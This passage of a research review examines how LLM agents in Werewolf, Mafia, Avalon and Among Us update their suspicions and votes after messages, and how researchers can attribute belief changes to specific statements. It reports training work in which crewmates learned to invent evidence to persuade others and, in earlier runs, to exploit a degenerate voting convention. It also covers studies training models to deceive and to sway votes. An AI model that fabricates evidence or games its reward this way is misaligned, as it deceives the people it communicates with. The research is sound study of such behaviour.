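On average, a direct accusation made the models more suspicious of the target and less suspicious of the accuser. When a villager made the accusation, the target's suspicion rating rose by 0.98 and the accuser's fell by 0.51. When a wolf made it, the target's rating rose by 0.74 and the accuser's fell by 0.34. Milder expressions of suspicion raised the target's rating only about half as much (0.49 from villagers and 0.30 from wolves), but they lowered the speaker's rating slightly more (0.57 and 0.40).

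The researchers then grouped the cases by how much the model had trusted the accuser beforehand, counting a prior rating of −3 or −2 as trust and +2 or +3 as distrust. The table shows the average shift in suspicion of the target. Its last column comes from a smaller, preliminary test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Accuser's true side and prior trust | All 40 open-weight configurations | Those with 30 billion parameters or more | Six closed models |
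|---|---|---|---|
| Villager, trusted | +0.94 | +0.96 | +0.63 |
| Villager, neutral | +0.71 | +0.72 | +0.35 |
| Villager, distrusted | +0.33 | +0.10 | −0.46 |
| Wolf, trusted | +0.96 | +1.00 | +0.81 |
| Wolf, neutral | +0.53 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
| Wolf, distrusted | +0.14 | −0.12 | −0.62 |

The open-weight models believed trusted wolves as readily as trusted villagers. The researchers conclude that a model which trusts the accuser accepts the accusation without considering that the accuser may be mistaken or lying. The equal shifts are weak evidence for this, because a model that has mistaken a wolf for a villager has no reason to treat the wolf's accusation differently, and its error was to trust the wolf earlier. It is also reasonable to move somewhat towards a trusted player's view, and the experiment sets no standard for how much is too much.

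If Gus is nearly certain that Ben is a wolf, Ben's accusation should make Finn look more innocent, because wolves seldom accuse their own partner. Yet the open-weight models on average became slightly more suspicious of the target. The larger ones became slightly less suspicious, and the closed models clearly less so. For the closed models, direct accusations by wolves backfired on average, shifting suspicion of the target by −0.13 and of the accuser by +0.50. Believing players one already distrusts thus seems to be a weakness of smaller models. Misplaced trust remains a problem even for the strongest models tested, since a wolf they had come to trust could still shift their suspicion of the target by +0.81.

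Stronger models were also better at telling the two sides apart before the accusation. On the seven-level scale, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated wolves 0.80 points more suspicious than villagers. The gap was about 1.3 points for open-weight models above 10 billion parameters and 2.01 points for closed models.

The researchers attribute the clean measurement partly to Werewolf's turns and single aim, finding the wolves, which make accusations frequent and prominent enough to study one at a time. They add that this may also amplify the credulity they found. The procedure may amplify it further, because the experimenter asks about the two players involved immediately after the accusation. In a negotiation or an ordinary group chat, a listener might ignore such a remark.

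### Questioning the players during the game

The models in the belief-shift study read finished games. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) question the players themselves during the game. Their program runs seven-player Mafia games and probes all living players after every public message. It can prompt them to rank the others by suspicion, guess each player's role and state their confidence, predict who suspects them, or name their next action. The program checks the role guesses against the true roles, and the predictions about suspicion against the other players' answers at the same moment.

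To find the messages after which a group changed its mind, Karpov and colleagues compare the players' top suspects before and after each one. If $q_t(j)$ is the share of players who suspect player $j$ most after message $t$, the change is

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |q_t(j) - q_{t-1}(j)|$$

The sum counts every switch twice, once for the suspect who loses support and once for the one who gains it, so the formula halves it. Unlike entropy, this measure registers Ben's successful reply to Cleo. Three of the seven players switch from one suspect to the other, so $D_t$ is 3/7.

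In one recorded game, six players are alive when Logan speaks. Before the message, three of them suspect Alex most, two suspect Gray and one suspects Casey. Afterwards, four suspect Gray and two suspect Logan, which gives a $D_t$ of 4/6 and lowers entropy from 1.46 to 0.92 bits. The next speaker, Finley, also criticises Gray, and the number who suspect Gray most rises to five. The group then eliminates Gray by five votes to one. Logan and Finley are both mafia, so the fall in entropy shows the group converging on a target that the mafia are pushing.

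How much a message appears to change a player's beliefs also depends on which question the program asks. After Finley's message, a player called Bailey named Gray instead of Logan as the top suspect. But when the program asked for Gray's role, Bailey still answered "villager", and confidence in that answer fell only from 80 to 75. Bailey then voted for Gray. An experimenter who had asked only about roles would have seen almost no change before the vote.

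Karpov and colleagues checked whether the probes disturb the game. They searched nearly 114,000 messages in the players' saved conversations and found no trace of a probe. They also ran 120 games with probes, of which the mafia won 84, and 120 without, of which it won 89. The difference of about 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. A large effect is unlikely, although the margin of error runs from 15 points fewer mafia wins with probes to 7 points more.

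Players' answers about whom they suspect are not very stable. Karpov and colleagues froze the game at nine points, asked for the top suspect five times at each, and compared every pair of answers from the same point. In 42 of the 90 pairs, the same player with the same information named two different suspects. All 42 came from the introductions and the nights, with none at the two voting points or the single discussion point. Early in the game, when players have little to go on, a change between two answers may therefore be noise. Answers may be much steadier during discussion, where most measurements are taken, but one frozen point is too few to establish this. In the full collection, the group's suspicions changed in 727 of 1,422 comparisons between neighbouring discussion messages, and an unknown share of these changes would have appeared even if nobody had spoken.

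The players' confidence figures are also unreliable. In 30 games played by a DeepSeek model in Russian, when players gave a confidence of 80 or more, it averaged about 90, but they were right only 61% of the time. They also overestimated how often others suspected them, predicting suspicion 1,105 times while the players concerned reported it only 420 times. Figures like Foaster's percentages are therefore better for comparing a player's answers over time than for judging how likely the player is to be right.

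### Do players vote for the player they suspect?

In the same 30 games, players voted for the top suspect they had named in a probe just before the vote in 176 of 204 cases (86%), compared with 23.5% for a random choice. The match rate varied widely between sets of games, with 452 of 456 votes matching for GPT-4o-mini but only 28 of 47 in another batch of DeepSeek games. In one case, Gray voted for Bailey just after calling Bailey a villager and Logan mafia.

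Researchers can also track beliefs by calculating them. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a separate program that estimates from the events of a nine-player Werewolf game how likely each player is to hold each role. Even when the program showed agents these estimates as advice, only about 21% of their actions agreed with what the estimates suggested. Some of the disagreement may be sound strategy, since a wolf has reason to vote against players it knows to be innocent, and a villager may have picked up something in the conversation that the program missed.

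In 200 pairs of games, each pair sharing a random seed, the good side nevertheless won 39% with the estimates and 20.5% without them. Gao and colleagues don't know why. Giving the estimates only to the wolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good players, which is hard to explain if the players benefit by acting on them. These results are a reason not to treat a vote as a record of what the voter believes, and not to use a calculated probability in place of asking the voter.

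### Judging single statements

Researchers can also question players about a message instead of about the other players. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) does this after every public statement, including explanations of votes, in eight-player Werewolf games with bidding. The speaker says privately whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the truth, diverted attention or made something up. Every other player says whether the statement seemed deceptive and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

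The program combines these scores into a running total for each pair of players:

$$S_{t+1} = 0.7\,s_t + 0.3\,S_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the listener's suspicion of the new statement and $S_t$ is the total so far. If Gus's total for Ben is 0.4 and Ben says something that Gus scores at 0.9, the total rises to 0.75. If Ben's next remark is harmless and scores 0.2, the total drops to 0.365, below where it started. Agarwal and colleagues intend the earlier history to temper overreactions, but with these weights the last two statements make up 91% of the total. The totals also shape the players' later decisions, so this measurement affects the game, unlike an answer that is discarded.

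The numbers are inconsistent, which makes them hard to use. According to the abstract, the 100 games contain 7,320 statements, and wolves deceived in 31% of their turns. The detailed results cover 324 statements, and wolves labelled 56 of their own 74 (76%) as deceptive. Villagers labelled 107 of their own 150 that way. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers report hedging and cautious omissions as deception, so the label covers much more than lying.

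In the main result on detection, when listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker had given it the same label 71 to 73% of the time. But if speakers label around 70% of all statements as deceptive, a listener who called every statement deceptive would do about as well. Given one deceptive and one honest statement, the listeners' suspicion scores ranked the deceptive one higher only 55 to 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Still, the design records both what the speaker intended and what each listener made of it, which a question about votes can't do. Checking the self-labels against the known roles, at least for claims about who is the seer or the doctor, would make the design stronger.

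### What Avalon's own votes reveal

Werewolf players normally vote once a day, so experimenters add simulated votes. Avalon players already vote publicly on each proposed team. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes five-player rules under which a quest can go through five proposals and a game through five quests, so the group may vote up to 25 times. Everyone votes at the same time, so nobody can copy another player's vote on the same team.

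*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) treats each of these votes as a prediction of whether the team contains an evil player. It checks the predictions against the true roles and gives each player an F1 score, which is high only if the player rejects most of the teams that contain an evil player and approves most of the others. In six-player games with people, the paper's agent, GRAIL, made better predictions than both the human players and agents built on the reasoning model o4-mini.

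GRAIL's votes follow from its beliefs, because a fixed rule makes it approve a team only if every member is more likely to be good than evil. Other players' votes are harder to interpret. A good player may approve a doubtful team because one more rejection would lose the game, or reject a sound one in the hope of joining the next. Evil players already know who is evil and vote to appear good, so only good players' votes are much use as evidence of belief.

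An approval vote is also a single yes or no about a whole team. If player 3 rejects a team of players 1 and 5 and then approves players 1 and 2, player 3 may suspect player 5, or may just want the rejections to end. The votes show that player 3's behaviour changed, but a whole discussion can take place between them, so linking the change to one message still requires a probe.

The other players learn about the secret choices on a quest only from the announced number of "fail" choices, but they can learn a lot from that number even if nobody speaks. Rahimirad and colleagues give an example with five players, two of them evil. A team of Alice and Bob fails, and then a team of Carol and Dave fails. Each team must contain one evil player, so the fifth player, Eve, is good. (Smaller versions of the DeepSeek-R1 model missed this, and one sample answer gives every player a 50% chance of being evil.)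 If a player starts to trust Eve after the second failed quest, the reason may be that failure and not anything Eve said.

Serrino and colleagues' agent, DeepRole, plays Avalon without conversation and bases its beliefs entirely on public events such as votes and quest results. A five-player game has 60 possible role assignments. DeepRole rules out those that contradict the record and weights the rest by how likely players in those roles would have been to act as they did. An experimenter could use a similar calculation as a baseline for games with talk. If a player's beliefs go beyond what the votes and quests support, the conversation is an obvious possible source.

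Implementations differ in what they let players see. In *Strategist* (2024), all players vote simultaneously on each team, as in the usual rules. In *Cooperation on the Fly* (2023), the agents vote secretly and write down their reasons. The researcher can read each vote in the log, but a secret vote can't make other players suspicious, so players in the two versions have different evidence to discuss.

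*Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon* (Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) presents data from 20 six-player games between humans. The data include 2,384 messages, every player's vote on the teams that went on quests, and the players' beliefs about one another's roles as the game went on. The players typed in turns with a time limit, so the order of messages and votes is as clear as in the games between models. Researchers can compare the beliefs with the votes to measure how often people approve a team they privately distrust.

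## When does a change after a message show that the message caused it?

Suppose a probe shows that Hana suspects Finn most. Gus then accuses Ben, and the next probe shows that Hana now suspects Ben. This doesn't show that Gus's message changed her mind, because she might have turned against Ben anyway. Even if Gus did persuade her, the village might have exiled Ben without her vote, in which case her change of mind didn't affect who won.

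To find out whether the message moved Hana, or changed the winner, an experimenter has to compare what happened with what would have happened if Gus had said something else. Let $h$ be the history of the game up to the moment before Gus speaks, $m$ his message, $m'$ an alternative message, and $Y$ the outcome of interest, such as Hana's suspicion of Ben, her vote or a village win. The effect of $m$ compared with $m'$ is

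$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h, do(m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h, do(m')]$$

Here $do(m)$ means that the experimenter inserts the message into the game instead of waiting for a player to choose it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs. The roles, the models and the text each player has already read stay the same. The players' reactions after the message may differ, since they are part of its effect.

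The size of the effect depends on what the accusation of Ben is compared with. Comparing it with a neutral remark measures the effect of accusing him. Comparing it with an accusation of Finn measures the effect of the choice of target, and comparing it with the same accusation in other words measures only the effect of the wording.

### A vote that would have happened anyway

Seven players are alive on the first day. Before Gus speaks, Cleo, Dan, Finn and Gus already intend to vote for Ben, while Ada, Ben and Hana intend to vote for Finn. The log then shows Gus accusing Ben, Hana switching her vote to Ben, and the group exiling Ben by five votes to two.

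Suppose the experimenter returns to the moment before Gus speaks and runs the rest of the day 100 times with the accusation and 100 times with a neutral remark. Hana votes to exile Ben in 90 of the runs with the accusation and 60 of those without it. The accusation raises the chance of that vote by 30 percentage points, but she would probably have voted the same way without it. If the other four keep to their intentions, Ben gets at least four of the seven votes in every run, so he is exiled either way. The accusation could still affect who wins, for example if the wolves choose their next victim based on who voted to exile Ben.

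Hana's vote can have played a part in the exile even when the effect on the exile is zero. *Responsibility and blame* discusses an election won 11–0, in which no single vote caused the victory if the test is whether the result would have changed without it. The paper gives each vote a degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other votes that would have to change before this one became decisive. At 11–0 that is 1/6. In a 6–5 result, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes, each winning vote scores 1. Hana's vote in the 5–2 exile scores 1/2, which describes her share in the result, not the probability that the result would have been different.

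Messages can also be redundant. If Cleo and Gus both accuse Ben and either accusation alone would have convinced Hana, removing just one changes nothing. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) tested this on recorded votes against innocent crewmates in Among Us games. The method deletes observations, earlier reasoning or memory from an agent's input and samples its vote again. In cases with redundant support, deleting the single most necessary item left the vote unchanged 99% of the time, while deleting a selected group of items left it unchanged 42% of the time. An experimenter who removes messages only one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they decided the vote.

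### Why before and after is not enough

Players choose their messages in response to the game. If Ben behaved oddly yesterday, Gus may accuse him because of it, and Hana may suspect him for the same reason without listening to Gus. Over many games, accusations would then predict exiles even if nobody listened to them.

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found a similar pattern in much simpler games. They trained pairs of agents that could send each other symbols while choosing actions for a payoff. The agents seemed to be communicating because each agent's symbols came to predict its own next action, but the symbols had no effect on the other agent. To detect influence, Lowe and colleagues hold the situation fixed, substitute each possible message in turn, and calculate how the receiver's action probabilities change. This is feasible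 with a handful of symbols, but an experimenter can try only a small sample of the sentences Gus might have said.

A message can also have an effect that doesn't show up as a correlation. If it makes the receiver choose one action in some situations and the opposite action in others, the two can cancel out in the average. An accusation in Werewolf may raise suspicion of its target when the listener trusts the accuser and lower it when the listener doesn't, as the belief-shift study found for closed models.

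Agents may also change their minds simply because they get another chance to think. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in an experiment outside games. Three copies of a small model answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again, for three rounds. In the control, the agents get the same number of rounds but see only their own earlier responses. When an agent changes its answer, the researchers check what it would have answered at the start of that round, before writing any new reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer already matched the new one in 65.4% of the changes made after reading other agents and 22.3% of those in the control. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was smaller, 52.4% against 35.4%.

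Reading the other agents' responses thus seems to have settled many of the changes before the agent wrote out its reasons. But agents also changed their answers when they had read nothing new, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed those changes to the last message. A similar control in Werewolf would give Hana another turn to think without a new message.

The probe can distort the comparison too. In MafiaScope, the experimenter can include a player's earlier answers in later probes, and Karpov and colleagues warn that this may anchor the new answers to the old ones. If the experimenter asks the same question after both $m$ and $m'$, anchoring is unlikely to create a difference between the answers, though it may shrink a real one. Recording the vote as well as the probe answer is useful because a message may change only one of them.

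### Replaying the game with a different message

The most direct way to estimate the effect of a message is to return to a saved state:

1. Just before the message, the program saves the roles, the state of the game and the text that every player has received.
2. From this state, the experimenter starts several runs with the original message and several with the alternative.
3. The players respond afresh in every run, including the runs with the original message.
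4. The experimenter compares the average belief, vote or result under the two messages.

Repeated runs with the original message are necessary because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same game can continue differently even when nothing has changed. A difference between one new run and the recorded game could come from this randomness, the message, or both.

Karpov and colleagues replayed eleven voting decisions from five games. For each decision, they sampled 500 statements the voter might have made and kept 19 that differed in meaning and covered different vote targets. They added the original statement and played one continuation from each of the 20, or 220 in all. In one case, the mafia won after a player called Dana made a statement, but the village won in three of the 20 continuations.

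Three wins in 20 is what one would expect if the village had a 15% chance of winning regardless of what Dana said, so the result doesn't show that Dana could have saved the village by choosing one of those three statements. The replacements also changed Dana's vote, which can affect the result even if nobody is persuaded. Karpov and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that estimating an effect would take repeated runs.

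If the village wins about half its games, an experimenter needs roughly 400 runs with each message to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in its win rate. Measuring a message's effect on the next belief or vote takes less computation because the rest of the game doesn't have to be played. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can read the probability of each possible vote directly instead of sampling votes many times.

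### Changing the wording but keeping the content

A replay with a completely different message can show that the message mattered, but not which part of it. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, from November 2026, separates a message's style from its content. In its version of Werewolf, an agent first chooses a structured speech act, such as recommending that player 2 vote to execute player 1. The model then puts this into words, and a rewriter can change the wording before anyone else sees it.

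The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the day with one player's statements rewritten in simpler, similar or more elaborate English. A player who criticised someone for "suppressing the Seer's information" might now say that they tried to "shut down the Seer's info" or "stifle" it. Automatic checks compared the players, targets, actions and reasons in each rewrite with the original. In about 1% of cases, the rewrite failed twice and the other players saw the original wording. All versions shared the same text up to the first rewritten statement, after which the players generated new responses.

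Even in replays with no rewriting, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original game. The figure was 2.1 points higher with simpler English, 1.8 points higher with elaborate English, and 2.1 points lower with a neutral paraphrase. If 16% of the votes changed in a single replay with simpler English, that would be little evidence that the wording changed them, because almost as many change without it.

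Simpler and more elaborate English each changed about four percentage points more votes than the neutral paraphrase did, but neither difference was significant after correcting for 15 comparisons. Part of the gap arises because the neutral paraphrase changed fewer votes than the unchanged message. The wording barely affected players' trust in the speaker, with margins of error of at most about 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. In a second experiment, rewriting statements to be blunt or friendly had no clear effect on votes or trust either. The two experiments used 4,335 replays.

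Readers could easily tell the simple versions from the elaborate ones, so the lack of an effect isn't because the change was too subtle to notice. A modest effect on votes is still possible, because the main measure counts how many votes differ from the original game, not whom they favour. It could miss a style that redirected votes without changing more of them. When the researchers checked whom the votes favoured, speakers using simple English received 0.09 more votes a day than those using the neutral paraphrase, on top of an average of about one, but this difference could be chance. The test was also limited to copies of one DeepSeek model and to replays lasting a single day.

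Some styles can't be separated from content. The researchers dropped indirect politeness from the experiment because both reviewers thought only 8% of those rewrites kept the original meaning. An accusation, for example, had become an invitation for everyone else to decide what the target's behaviour meant. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a rewrite that had passed automatic checks kept its meaning.

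Batra and colleagues test the parts of a message separately. When Qwen3.5-9B saw only another agent's final answer, its odds of choosing that answer over its own previous one rose by a factor of about 1.8. When it saw only the reasoning, they rose by a factor of about 3.7. This suggests that arguments are more persuasive than bare answers, although reasoning often reveals the answer it supports.

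They also swapped the labels on two responses, so that a model saw another agent's text as its own earlier opinion. Across three models, this multiplied the odds in favour of that text by two to four, while moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect. In Werewolf, an experimenter could similarly attribute the same accusation to a player Hana trusts and to one she doesn't. This wouldn't work cleanly for statements such as "I am the seer", which make a different claim when another player says them.

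### Reducing the game to one listener

In a full game, a message may persuade someone whose vote doesn't affect the result. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) avoids this by shrinking the game until one listener decides it. Its version, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the only night, the mafioso kills a random villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors each speak twice and then vote. Since the detective and the mafioso have strong reason to vote against each other, the remaining villager normally decides who wins.

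A player's stated belief can fail to predict its vote, even when there is only one listener. In one recorded game, the detective names the mafioso straight away. The villager, played by Claude Sonnet 4, says it is leaning towards believing the detective but then votes against the detective, and the mafia wins.

Costa and Vicente predict $p$, the mafia's chance of winning, from one number for each player:

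$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v(m-d)$$

Here $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving (no longer a message), $d$ is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. If $m$ and $d$ are equal, or if $v$ is zero, each side wins half the time. If $d$ exceeds $m$ by 0.6 and $v$ is 1, the mafia wins about 35% of games. With a more perceptive villager, whose $v$ is 2, that falls to 23%. A negative $v$ describes a villager who tends to believe the less convincing speaker.

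They fitted the formula to 14,000 games among ten since-superseded models, covering 140 combinations of models in the three roles. To test it, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the combinations and predicted their results from the rest. The average squared error was 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting 50%, which they report as a 76.6% improvement. But the mafia won only 35.4% of all games, and always predicting that figure would have given an error of about 0.0099, which the formula improves on by roughly 26%. The formula therefore captures real differences between models, but far less than the 76.6% suggests. Every combination tested used the same model in at least two roles, so the results don't show how well the formula predicts games among three different models.

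The formula assigns credit to players rather than to individual messages, because $d$ covers everything a detective says. Some of the differences it summarises are simple. As detective, GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion in 99.8% of games, while in 69.9% of games Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role.

Mini-Mafia also shows how randomisation can replace replay. Because the program draws the speaking order at random, detectives who speak last don't differ systematically from those who speak earlier. Detectives won 71.7% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 64.6% overall. With so many games, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The program also assigns names at random, and players called Bob won 2.2 points more often than players called Diana, although names give no evidence about roles.

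### Training as a test of attribution

A researcher who trains an agent to persuade must decide which of its messages to reward, a problem known as credit assignment. If the rewards go to messages that merely came before a good result, the agent may learn little or learn the wrong thing. Training is therefore a practical test of a method for identifying which messages caused a result.

Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward each message for how it changes beliefs. They use a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. The program probes the living crewmates' intended votes before the discussion and after every message, and adds up the probabilities they give to the true impostor. If $B_t$ is this sum after the message and $B_{t'}$ the sum before it, the speaker's reward is

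$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

If three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the impostor before a message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 after it, the speaker earns 0.4, the increase in the total. Impostors receive the opposite reward, so they learn to lower the total.

Sarkar and colleagues describe this reward as modelling the causal effect of the message. For a single message, it is only a before-and-after difference, which includes any change in the speaker's own belief. Training partly corrects for this because the model tries many different messages and the learning algorithm compares each reward with the expected reward for that situation. A belief change that would have followed any message should therefore earn little credit in the long run.

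The agents also learn to interpret discussions by predicting the impostor, which Sarkar and colleagues call listening. Crewmates trained in both listening and speaking won about twice as often as those trained only on game rewards. Most of the gain came from listening. Models that had learned to listen already shared their suspicions without a separate reward for speaking.

The trained crewmates often invented evidence to get others to vote for the real impostor. The reward encourages this, because it depends on whether beliefs become more accurate, not on whether the message is true. In some earlier training runs, the crewmates learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. They won almost every game at first, but the trick would have failed against an impostor who knew about it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate out of the training,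 so that the crewmates couldn't all adopt the same convention.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing a message with its alternatives. During training, a model writes eight versions of a statement for the same point in the game. A second model stands in for the next player and calculates how likely each version makes three replies favorable to the speaker and three unfavorable ones. Since all eight versions follow the same history, the history can't explain the differences in their scores. Rewriting a basic agent's statements with the trained model raised its win rate from 35.0% to 39.7% in Werewolf and from 48.7% to 56.4% in Avalon. The method works only when the next speaker is known in advance, as in games with fixed turns but not in asynchronous chat. It also measures a message's effect on a simulated reply, not on the real listener's vote.

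The October 2026 study by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, whose win-or-loss reward produced unstable learning, also gave separate rewards for reading other players and for influencing them. The reading tasks were its role-guessing tests. In one influence task, based on Avalon, the other agents voted on a team, read a message from the trained agent and voted again. The second used One Night Werewolf, a short version with a single night and vote. The trained agent had to draw votes away from the wolf and towards a player it chose.

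The table shows gains from the start to the end of training, in percentage points. The study reports the influence gains as percentages, but these appear to be percentage points.

| Model | Reading: good or evil in Avalon | Reading: wolves in Werewolf | Influence: team votes in Avalon | Influence: votes in One Night Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 | 19 | 21 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 18 | 13 | 3 |
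| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 11 | 21 | 18 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | no final result | 9 | 16 | 29 |

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues conclude that models learn to read others more reliably than to influence them. The evidence comes mainly from One Night Werewolf, where three of the five models improved by six points or less at influencing others. On Avalon team votes, the gains in influence are about as large as those in reading. How well a model learns to influence others seems to depend heavily on the task, and learning may be easier when the message concerns one specific proposal and the vote follows immediately.

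The Avalon task has no control in which the other agents vote again after a neutral message, so some of them may have changed their votes anyway. But such changes would happen at the start of training as well as at the end, so they can't easily explain the improvement. What the models learned is less clear. The researchers note that a message may succeed through evidence, clarity, repetition, confidence or a quirk of the listening model. In each of four repeated runs of the One Night Werewolf task, Qwen2.5-7B improved and its messages grew longer.

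An agent that tries to influence others without sound judgement can hurt its own side. In a separate test without training, the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others while playing for the village. Its win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also prompted it to keep track of who was likely to be a wolf, its win rate was 34%.

Finally, they trained whole teams with rewards for both reading and influence. In nine-player Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%, and the trained village won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine other models playing the wolves. The researchers did not reward winning itself, so they take the higher win rate as a sign that the social skills carried over to the result. But they did reward intermediate successes such as exiling an opponent, and the village wins by exiling all the wolves. One trained model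 also played every villager, so some of the improvement may come from copies learning to follow one another. Sarkar and colleagues had reduced this risk by leaving one player untrained.

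## How much of the result is due to talk, and how much to the rule about turns?

A village that wins 30% of its games may have played well or badly, depending on how often it would have won by exiling players at random. That random win rate, the zero-information baseline, depends only on the rules. Without it, we can infer little from a village's win rate about what the players learned from talking.

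### What random exiles achieve

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, strips the game down to wolves and villagers, with no seer or doctor. One random player leaves each day, and the wolves kill a villager each night. Let $V(n,m)$ be the village's chance of winning when $n$ players, $m$ of them wolves, are about to vote. The vote hits a wolf with probability $m/n$, and by the next vote two players have gone, so

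$$V(n,m) = \frac{m}{n}\,V(n-2,\,m-1) + \frac{n-m}{n}\,V(n-2,\,m)$$

$V$ is 1 once no wolves are left and 0 once the wolves have won.

Take eight players, two of them wolves, in a game that starts by day and that the wolves win only when they outnumber the villagers. The first vote hits a wolf a quarter of the time. Six players then remain after the night, one of them a wolf, and the village's chance from there is 11/16. If the vote misses, both wolves are among the remaining six, and the chance is 3/8. The baseline is

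$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{11}{16} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{3}{8} = \frac{29}{64}$$

or about 45%. Now let the game start at night, and let the wolves win as soon as they equal the villagers in number. Seven players are alive at the first vote. A hit leaves the village with a chance of 7/15 and a miss with 2/15, so the baseline is

$$\frac{2}{7}\cdot\frac{7}{15} + \frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{2}{15} = \frac{8}{35}$$

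or about 23%. The same calculation gives the other two combinations of these rules.

| Village's chance with eight players and two wolves | Wolves must outnumber the villagers | Wolves need only equal them |
|---|---|---|
| Day first | 29/64 (45%) | 5/32 (16%) |
| Night first | 8/35 (23%) | 8/35 (23%) |

The starting phase matters because it decides whether an even or an odd number of players votes. If play starts by day, the number is even, so a day can begin with two wolves and two villagers, or one of each. The village then gets another vote under the first ending rule but has already lost under the second. If play starts at night, the number is odd, and the two sides can be equal only right after an exile. The wolves' next kill would put them ahead, so the ending rule makes no difference.

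Adding villagers doesn't always help the village either. Migdał calculates that a lone mafia member wins 37.5% of games with four players but 40.6% of games with nine. Comparisons between groups of different sizes, or between studies with different house rules, therefore need a separate baseline for each group or study.

### Random votes and random exiles

*Werewolf Arena* reports a much lower figure. The village won 1.2% of 100,000 games simulated without debate, which the paper presents as a sign of how much the village depends on strategic communication.

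Their simulation, like the calculation that gave 23%, starts at night and lets the wolves win when the sides are equal. But the calculation exiles one random player a day, while in the simulation each player votes independently for a random other player (wolves avoid each other), and nobody is exiled unless one player receives more than half of the votes. With seven players alive on the first day, a majority forms only about 6% of the time, and a majority against a wolf forms about 0.7% of the time. The village therefore rarely exiles anyone, while the wolves keep killing. The simulation also includes a doctor who protects random players, but a doctor helps the village and so can't explain why 1.2% is so far below 23%.

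The villagers could close most of that gap without learning anything about anyone's role. In a procedure Migdał describes, every player calls out a number, and the remainder when the total is divided by the number of players picks a seat. As long as the villagers are in the majority and all vote for that seat, one random player leaves each day. The 1.2% therefore shows that a village almost certainly loses if it can't coordinate its votes. Because the figure would rise sharply if players talked only to agree on a target, it doesn't measure how much they learn from accusations and defences.

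For comparison, the designers added a seer who announces every wolf she finds and whom everyone believes, and they report that the village then won 100% of games. Their published algorithm can't produce that result, because the wolves kill the seer on the first night in about 15% of games, before she has investigated anyone, and the village goes back to voting at random.

Even the procedure with numbers depends on the speaking rule. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, proved that it is the citizens' best strategy in a game without detectives if all players announce their numbers at the same time. The procedure fails when players take turns, because the last speaker hears the other numbers before choosing. If Ben, a wolf, goes last of seven players, he can add up the other six numbers and choose the one that makes the total point to Cleo.

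### Taking the talk away

Another way to measure what talk contributes is to have the same kind of players play without it. *RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021) did this with agents that had no language. The villagers learned by trial and error to vote and to send one another signals with no preset meaning, while the wolves followed a fixed policy. With nine players, three of them wolves, the village wins 3.1% of games under random play. Trained villagers won 4.4% without signals, 19% with a single yes-or-no signal and 45% with nine such signals.

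A larger channel didn't always help the village. With 21 players, the village won 42% of games with no signal, 25% with a single yes-or-no signal and 98% with nine signals. Brandizzi and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the single-signal case, and they don't conclude that the signal itself did harm. The wolves couldn't learn, so they never adapted to the channel or found ways to lie over it.

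Even without signals, the 21-player villages won far more often than the 11.6% expected from random play. Players could still see one another's votes, which are also a form of communication. In their large study, Huang and Xiao treat games without talk separately from games without information.

The analysis covers 7,416 Mafia games among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. The games start by day and have no doctor and, except in one variant, no detective. The mafia win only when they outnumber the citizens, so if votes were random, the citizens would win 29/64 of the smallest games, which have eight players and two mafia. The groups play under broadcast, under turn-taking or in silence, where they vote without making statements. The comparisons use matched games, in which the same seats hold the same roles under each rule, except for one group composition under turn-taking.

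The players also carry experience from game to game. After each game, every agent sees all the roles and the full public record, then rewrites its private strategy notes. Its successor receives those notes and a newly drawn role. Most of these chains of agents run for 60 generations.

To measure how well a group finds the mafia, Huang and Xiao compare each vote with a random one:

$$\text{logit}(q) = \text{logit}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right) + \theta$$

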